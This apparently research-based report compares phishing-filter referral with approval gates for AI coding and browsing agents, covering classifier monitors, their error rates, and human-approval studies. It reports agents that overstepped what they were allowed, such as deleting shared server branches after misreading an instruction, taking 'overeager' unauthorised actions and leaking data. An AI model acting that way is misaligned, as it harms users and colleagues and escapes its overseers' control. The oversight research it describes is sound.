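One objection to referring uncertain cases to experts is that there are too few of them. Yao and Chae (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that many regions are short of breast radiologists while the number of examinations keeps rising. Security teams face similar limits. Microsoft says that some organisations let users sort quarantined phishing to supplement a small security team.

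Whether there are enough experts depends on how many emails the software sends them. In the earlier example, 50 of a company's 10,000 emails fell into the grey zone, and checking them would take an analyst less than two hours. At the hospital where a badly set cut-off produced 2,000 false alarms a day, checking them would take analysts 67 hours a day. Referral requires better calibration than warnings do because an employer notices paying for 67 hours of work more readily than 2,000 recipients each losing half a minute.

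Experts can also save time by skipping the cases that look safest, though this leads to some misses. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian analysis of past examinations in which software could have cut human reading by about 70 percent while missing 2.7 percent of the cancers found in screening. Shah and colleagues propose choosing cases by how likely the expert's answer is to change the action. In their tests on chest X-rays, this made better use of a limited number of reviews than picking the cases where the model was least certain, if enough cases lay near the decision boundary.

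Delay is a bigger problem for email than for screening, where a normal result typically takes up to two weeks. A payment to a new bank account can wait an hour for an analyst, but a login code that expires in ten minutes can't. Unless someone is on duty around the clock, the company has to choose between a warning and an automatic decision for urgent mail.

Experts also follow the machine, but in Bono's trial it misled them mainly when it called a phishing email harmless. Analysts who saw that verdict missed the phishing email 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for those without AI. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, analysts who saw the verdict made mistakes 54 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without AI, a difference that could be chance. Bono had to create these wrong verdicts artificially, so real ones may be easier or harder to catch. The German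 radiologists also spent less time on examinations tagged as normal, with a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for those without a tag or alert.

Hiding the reassuring verdict until the expert has decided would avoid this, but the expert would save no time. Hiding the verdict is practical only for the random sample of automatically handled mail that a company has to check anyway. If analysts get a few of the closed emails each week, mixed with the flagged ones and without a verdict, they should catch about 83 percent of the phishing among the closed emails, as the analysts without AI did.

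## AI agents that ask their users for approval

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or filling in web forms. Suppose a programmer asks one to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. Deleting branches from the programmer's own laptop does little damage, but deleting them from the shared server could destroy a colleague's work, and the request doesn't specify which ones to delete. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent inside the company that deleted branches on a server after misreading an instruction.

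The agent's developer can sort such actions much as a filter sorts mail. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls this an "approval gate". Some rules block dangerous actions, others let low-risk ones through, and a person decides about the rest. The rules depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

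Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. In Manual mode, the default for individual and team subscribers until August 2026, it reads files without asking but stops before most actions that change a file, run a command or reach the internet. It shows the user the action and waits for them to approve it, refuse it or tell the program not to ask again about such commands. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, users can also write standing rules, and a rule that denies an action applies in every mode.

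OpenAI's Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It asks for approval only when an action would reach outside the sandbox, and users can approve either that one action or all actions of that type for the session. Other products offer more choices. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes one that lets users edit an action before approving it and another that lets them comment on a plan.

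Claude Code and Codex base these prompts on the type of action or what it would access, not on a probability, so the user can't judge from a prompt how likely the action is to do harm.

Users approve nearly every action that Claude Code asks them about. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93 percent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97 percent. A high rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless, because if 1 action in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer still approves 99. It is more telling that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, which shows that they do object when asked about what they want done.

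Many users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all of them. Of the 107 software practitioners questioned in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

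Reading an approval prompt carefully may not help much, because it usually shows a command but not what it will do. *python3 setup.py* looks routine, but it runs whatever is in the file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge.

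### Automatic approval

Since August 2026, Anthropic has been replacing the user with a second model, which it calls a classifier. In this *auto mode*, Claude Code handles an action in the following order:

1. It lets the agent read files, and it follows the user's own rules unless they are so broad that they would allow almost any command.
2. It lets the agent edit most files in the project folder, since programmers can usually restore earlier versions.
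3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is told to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier looks at it again and reasons before deciding.
5. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return. According to Anthropic's current documentation, users can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one to be retried. This list is more like a phishing filter's quarantine folder than a warning.

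Anthropic published the classifier's error rates in the engineering article. An action is "overeager" when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5 percent | 6.6 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Both checks | 0.4 percent | 17 percent | 5.7 percent |

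Because the sample has only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Of 10,000 harmless actions, the quick check flags 850, and the second check clears all but 40 of them. The 810 that are flagged and then cleared are the closest thing to a grey zone. Anthropic sends them to a slower model instead of the user, much as Gmail can run extra checks on a suspicious message before delivering it. The second check still blocks about 89 percent of the overeager actions that the first one flags (83/93.4). A user who replaced the second check would have to do as well while answering about 850 prompts for every 10,000 harmless actions.

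*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in Codex. In the paper's illustration, which is based on use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay in the sandbox and need no approval. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Instead, a reviewing model approves 713 and denies seven. After four of the denials the agent finds a safer way, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of overeager actions.

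The user's answer isn't always final. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer considers a user's override but can deny the action again if its policy doesn't allow an exception. Microsoft's mail service similarly doesn't let users release high-confidence phishing themselves.

### Whether people catch harmful actions

Anthropic also compared people with the classifier. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The remaining counts in this table follow from the published ones:

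| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row matters most for the design of a grey zone. People caught six (5 percent) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Adding a human check after the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

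The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. People who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, so the decline may partly reflect who was still being tested by then.

Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers were not risking their own files. People working on their own projects are probably more careful. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which makes them easier for a classifier to catch, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment. Anthropic concedes in the engineering article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

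Anthropic's figures from real use support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The two modes may also differ in how many harmless sessions get flagged, which would change the percentages.

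### Agents that browse and buy

People do much better when the prompt describes an everyday action in plain language. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

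One group had to approve or refuse each of the agent's actions. They refused 59.6 percent of the actions that went too far and 5.9 percent of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. This is above the 1.5 needed for the phishing band and far above the d′ of Alice's players.

A second group used a grey zone. A model let eight actions through and asked the participant about the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. Participants refused 53.9 percent of those seven. They completed 96.9 percent of the necessary actions overall, so they must have refused about 11 percent of the three necessary ones they were asked about. These two refusal rates give a d′ of about 1.3. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, refusing all ten requests would have caused slightly fewer mistakes per person (3.0 instead of 3.6), because seven of the ten requests were unwanted, which would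 be an extraordinary rate for a real agent.

A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group stopped only 39.6 percent of the excessive actions, mostly because they approved two thirds of the ones they were asked about. Setting rules may have made them less watchful, though Yan recruited some of this group later and without random assignment.

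The study lasted about 11 minutes, too short for participants to get used to the prompts. Some of the "mistakes" were also debatable. In the group that approved every action, 88 percent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The task didn't include a call, but many people would be glad of the help.

Commercial browsing agents ask for approval at similar points. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Operator sought confirmation before sensitive steps such as placing an order. The study looked at website designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. But they paid less attention to the rest of the page, and they were frustrated when the agent chose among several valid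 options without asking. A confirmation before the order lets someone stop the purchase, but by then the agent may already have picked the wrong product.

### Five assumptions behind the design

The case for giving agents the phishing design rests on five assumptions:

1. The system can separate clear cases from unclear ones.
2. The person knows something that the system doesn't.
3. The person can use that knowledge at the prompt.
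4. Waiting for an answer costs little.
5. A wrong answer does tolerable harm.

For mail, the first is roughly true, at least once a company has corrected the filter's percentages. For agents, it depends on how clearly the user has described the task. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic checkers of three products in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave the agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs, and many of the requests left open which files or jobs the agent could touch. The researchers then had each checker judge the same recorded actions again, with and without a sentence stating the limits:

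| Product | Forbidden actions approved | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67 percent | 8 percent | 42 percent | 2 percent |
| Codex | 92 percent | 20–26 percent | 10 percent | 3 percent |
| Qwen Code | 80 percent | 20 percent | 29 percent | 2 percent |

Without the limits, m + f is slightly above 1 for all three checkers, which is no better than guessing. The decisions were also unstable. Claude Code's checker approved 54 percent of the forbidden actions when it first judged them, during the original runs, and 67 percent when it judged them again. The benchmark deliberately uses vague requests, so the checkers should do better in ordinary use. But an agent would most need to ask its user when a request is vague, and these checkers couldn't identify which actions to ask about.

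### What the user knows

The same experiment is the best evidence for the second assumption. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A typical rule was that the agent could delete only the user's own files. Switching to a stronger model didn't help Codex, since greater intelligence can't make up for not knowing what the user wanted. It approved 82 of 84 forbidden actions, up from 77. Similarly, Anthropic found that in most of its classifier's mistakes, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

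The accountant who remembers the supplier's phone call has the same kind of advantage over a mail filter. But mail recipients often have no such knowledge, as with the notice about an expiring password, while an agent's users always know something about what they asked for. In this respect, sending uncertain decisions to people suits agents better than mail.

However, the user can share this knowledge before the agent starts, and that seems to work better than waiting for an approval prompt. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. The share of tasks with the correct final result rose from 25 to 94 percent for Claude Code and from 34 to 99 percent for Codex. These limits came from the benchmark's answer key and were complete, but real users will forget some. Yan's participants, who had to make rules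 for whole categories such as spending, mostly postponed the decision. It is probably easier to say "only delete my own branches" than to decide in advance about all deletions.

Claude Code already treats a user's instruction such as "don't push" as a limit, and its classifier blocks attempts to upload code until the user lifts it. The limit can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

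Users know much less about whether the agent has done the work properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect that the visible tests didn't catch. They found and fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. The six beginners fixed 16.7 percent and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1 percent, but these groups are small. People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures that had a confidence rating.

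The choice of what to ask users will matter more as agents take on work their users couldn't do themselves. A beginner can't reliably tell whether a database command is correct but knows best whether they wanted the old records deleted. Under learning to defer, an agent more skilled than its user should therefore ask what the user wants and leave technical correctness to tests, another model or an expert.

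### Using that knowledge at the prompt

The testers approved 86 percent of dangerous commands, while Yan's participants approved 40 percent of excessive actions. Differences between the two groups' tasks may help explain the gap. Yan's participants had just read their goals, saw only 18 actions and met unwanted ones often. The testers met one dangerous command among many harmless ones, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. The form of the question probably mattered too, because people can easily compare "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" with what they asked for, but they first have to work out what a line of code does.

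A better prompt for the programmer would be "Twelve of these branches belong to colleagues. Delete them too?" To write it, the system has to determine what the command would do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs the command first, records its effects and keeps the result only if an approver allows it. In the paper, the approver is a language model, but a person could use the same record. This works for changes to files but not for an email or a payment, which has already gone out by the time anyone sees the record.

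A phishing warning is harder to improve. The filter can show which site a link leads to, but it can't test whether the sender is honest.

### Volume, delay and silence

If 50 of every 10,000 emails fall in the grey zone, as in the earlier example, an accountant who gets 50 emails a day would see a warning about once every four days. At that rate, the accountant would need 200 working days to see as many warnings as it took for the testers' catch rate to drop to 5 percent. An agent's user may face hundreds of prompts in a single session.

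Waiting does little harm for most mail, apart from login codes and urgent orders. It is a bigger problem for agents, because the work stops until the user answers. One of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions with auto mode as it did under the previous default.

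If nobody answers, both designs are fairly safe, because an unopened email does nothing and an agent waiting for approval doesn't act. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it denies actions that need approval unless the user has arranged another way to approve them. This leaves work unfinished, which gives users a reason to turn the prompts off. Employees usually can't switch off their company's mail filter, but an agent's user can often remove all the checks with one setting. An agent that asks too often may therefore end up with less supervision than one that asks rarely.

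### The harm from a wrong answer

Someone who ignores a phishing warning and opens the link can still stop before entering a password, but approving an agent's action is usually the last step before it happens. Programmers can undo most edits to a project's files, but they can't undo the leak of a password or the deletion of data with no backup. The harm can also fall on people who never saw the prompt. At Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent from deleting jobs, which would have shut down AI training on hundreds of processors. A phishing victim can also expose a whole company, but usually has to give an attacker something first.

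Wrongly refusing an agent's action often does little harm, because the agent can try something else. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative more than half the time when an action was denied. A person who refuses a genuine email has no alternative unless they contact the sender. So for agents, the harm from a needless refusal, A, is usually much smaller than the harm from a bad action, B. The phishing band of 60 to 95 percent implied that A was twelve times B.

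Suppose a bad action does 100 times as much harm as a needless refusal. The testers' miss rate m was 86.4 percent, and since users refuse 3 percent of all prompts and most actions are harmless, f is about 3 percent. The cut-off formulas then give

lower odds: 0.01 × 0.03/0.136 = 0.0022

upper odds: 0.01 × 0.97/0.864 = 0.0112

The system should therefore ask the user only when the chance of harm is between about 0.2 and 1.1 percent. Above that, it should block the action and let the agent look for another way. With the error rates of Yan's first group, the range is 0.1 to 2.3 percent. Counting the user's time would narrow both ranges. The figures also assume that a refusal does little harm, which isn't true if it halts a night's work. But the 60 to 95 percent band would be too high under any similar assumptions, because it would let an agent take actions with an even chance of doing harm without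 asking anyone.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of some AI systems, though not of most coding or shopping agents. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much, interpret that output correctly, override it and stop the system. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

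These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law published in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices, they will apply from August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

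An approval prompt lets the overseer override the system, but Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to understand what they are deciding. A prompt that shows only a command would be hard to defend under that requirement if the overseer can't tell what the command does.
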